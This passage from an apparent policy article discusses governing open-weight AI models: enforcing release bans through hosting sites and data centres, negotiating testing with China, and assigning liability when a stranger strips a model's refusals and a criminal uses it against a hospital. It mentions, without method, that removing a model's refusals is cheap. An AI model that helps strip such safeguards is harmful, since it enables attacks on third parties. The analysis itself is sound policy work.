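If a model fails a mandatory test, someone has to keep its weights off the internet, which MacCarthy thinks is more feasible than critics suppose. People usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four companies are subject to American law. He compares a ban on releasing such models to bans on guns and child abuse imagery, which still protect the public even though criminals break them. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate users.

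MacCarthy is persuasive about casual offenders, who will mostly look for a model on well-known sites and rarely own the hardware to run a large one. He is less persuasive about organised criminals, because they need only one copy. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on an ordinary hard drive, and the US government has no authority over Chinese hosting platforms such as ModelScope. Hosting platforms also struggle to track altered copies, because restrictions on the original often disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

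Data centres look like a better place to enforce a rule than download sites, because an attacker running a large model needs many chips for as long as the attack lasts. The November rule already requires some overseas data centres to identify their customers. But it is meant to keep Chinese companies from using American chips, and no one can tell from a customer's name which model the customer is running or why.

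MacCarthy concludes that the main gap is overseas and that closing it requires cooperation, particularly with China. He would require safety tests for any model sold in the United States, partly to give American negotiators something to bargain with. Amodei also says testing would have to include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

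Hedlin adds that the United States would negotiate from a better position if it had frontier open models of its own, because both governments would then be accepting comparable limits. A proposal that affected only Chinese models would look like an attempt to damage China's industry. He suggests that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Under this plan, however, more capable open models would come out before there was any agreement on how to test them.

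### Who is liable for a modified model?

Suppose a developer publishes the imagined model, a stranger alters it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, a website hosts the altered copy, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The criminal is responsible, but may be impossible to find or unable to pay damages. Concordia AI and Z.ai leave open who else should be liable when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

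A developer can forbid misuse in its licence, but this protects the developer more than potential victims such as hospitals. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

EU law treats a person who modifies a model as its new provider, with a provider's duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. The stranger would almost certainly not count, because removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost Anthropic a tiny fraction of what it costs to train such a model. The measure helps identify companies that substantially rebuild a model, but it misses cheap changes that make a model much more dangerous.

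Hosting companies are easier to find, and they can delete a file. Making them liable for stripped models they know about would give them a reason to act on warnings. But if they were liable for everything on their sites, they might remove harmless research models as a precaution, since a site like Hugging Face hosts too many models to test each one thoroughly. Liability for hosting Chinese models, an idea that came up in July, would not cover stripped American models.

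Courts or legislators could instead hold the original developer responsible for changes that it should have expected. These would include removing a model's refusals of harmful requests, since developers now know that people do this. The rule would reward companies that filter hazardous material from their training data or withhold the weights of their most dangerous models. Legislators could apply it only to models above a set level of capability, so that universities and small firms aren't scared out of publishing anything. However, a developer with no staff or property in the country where the harm occurred could ignore the judgment.
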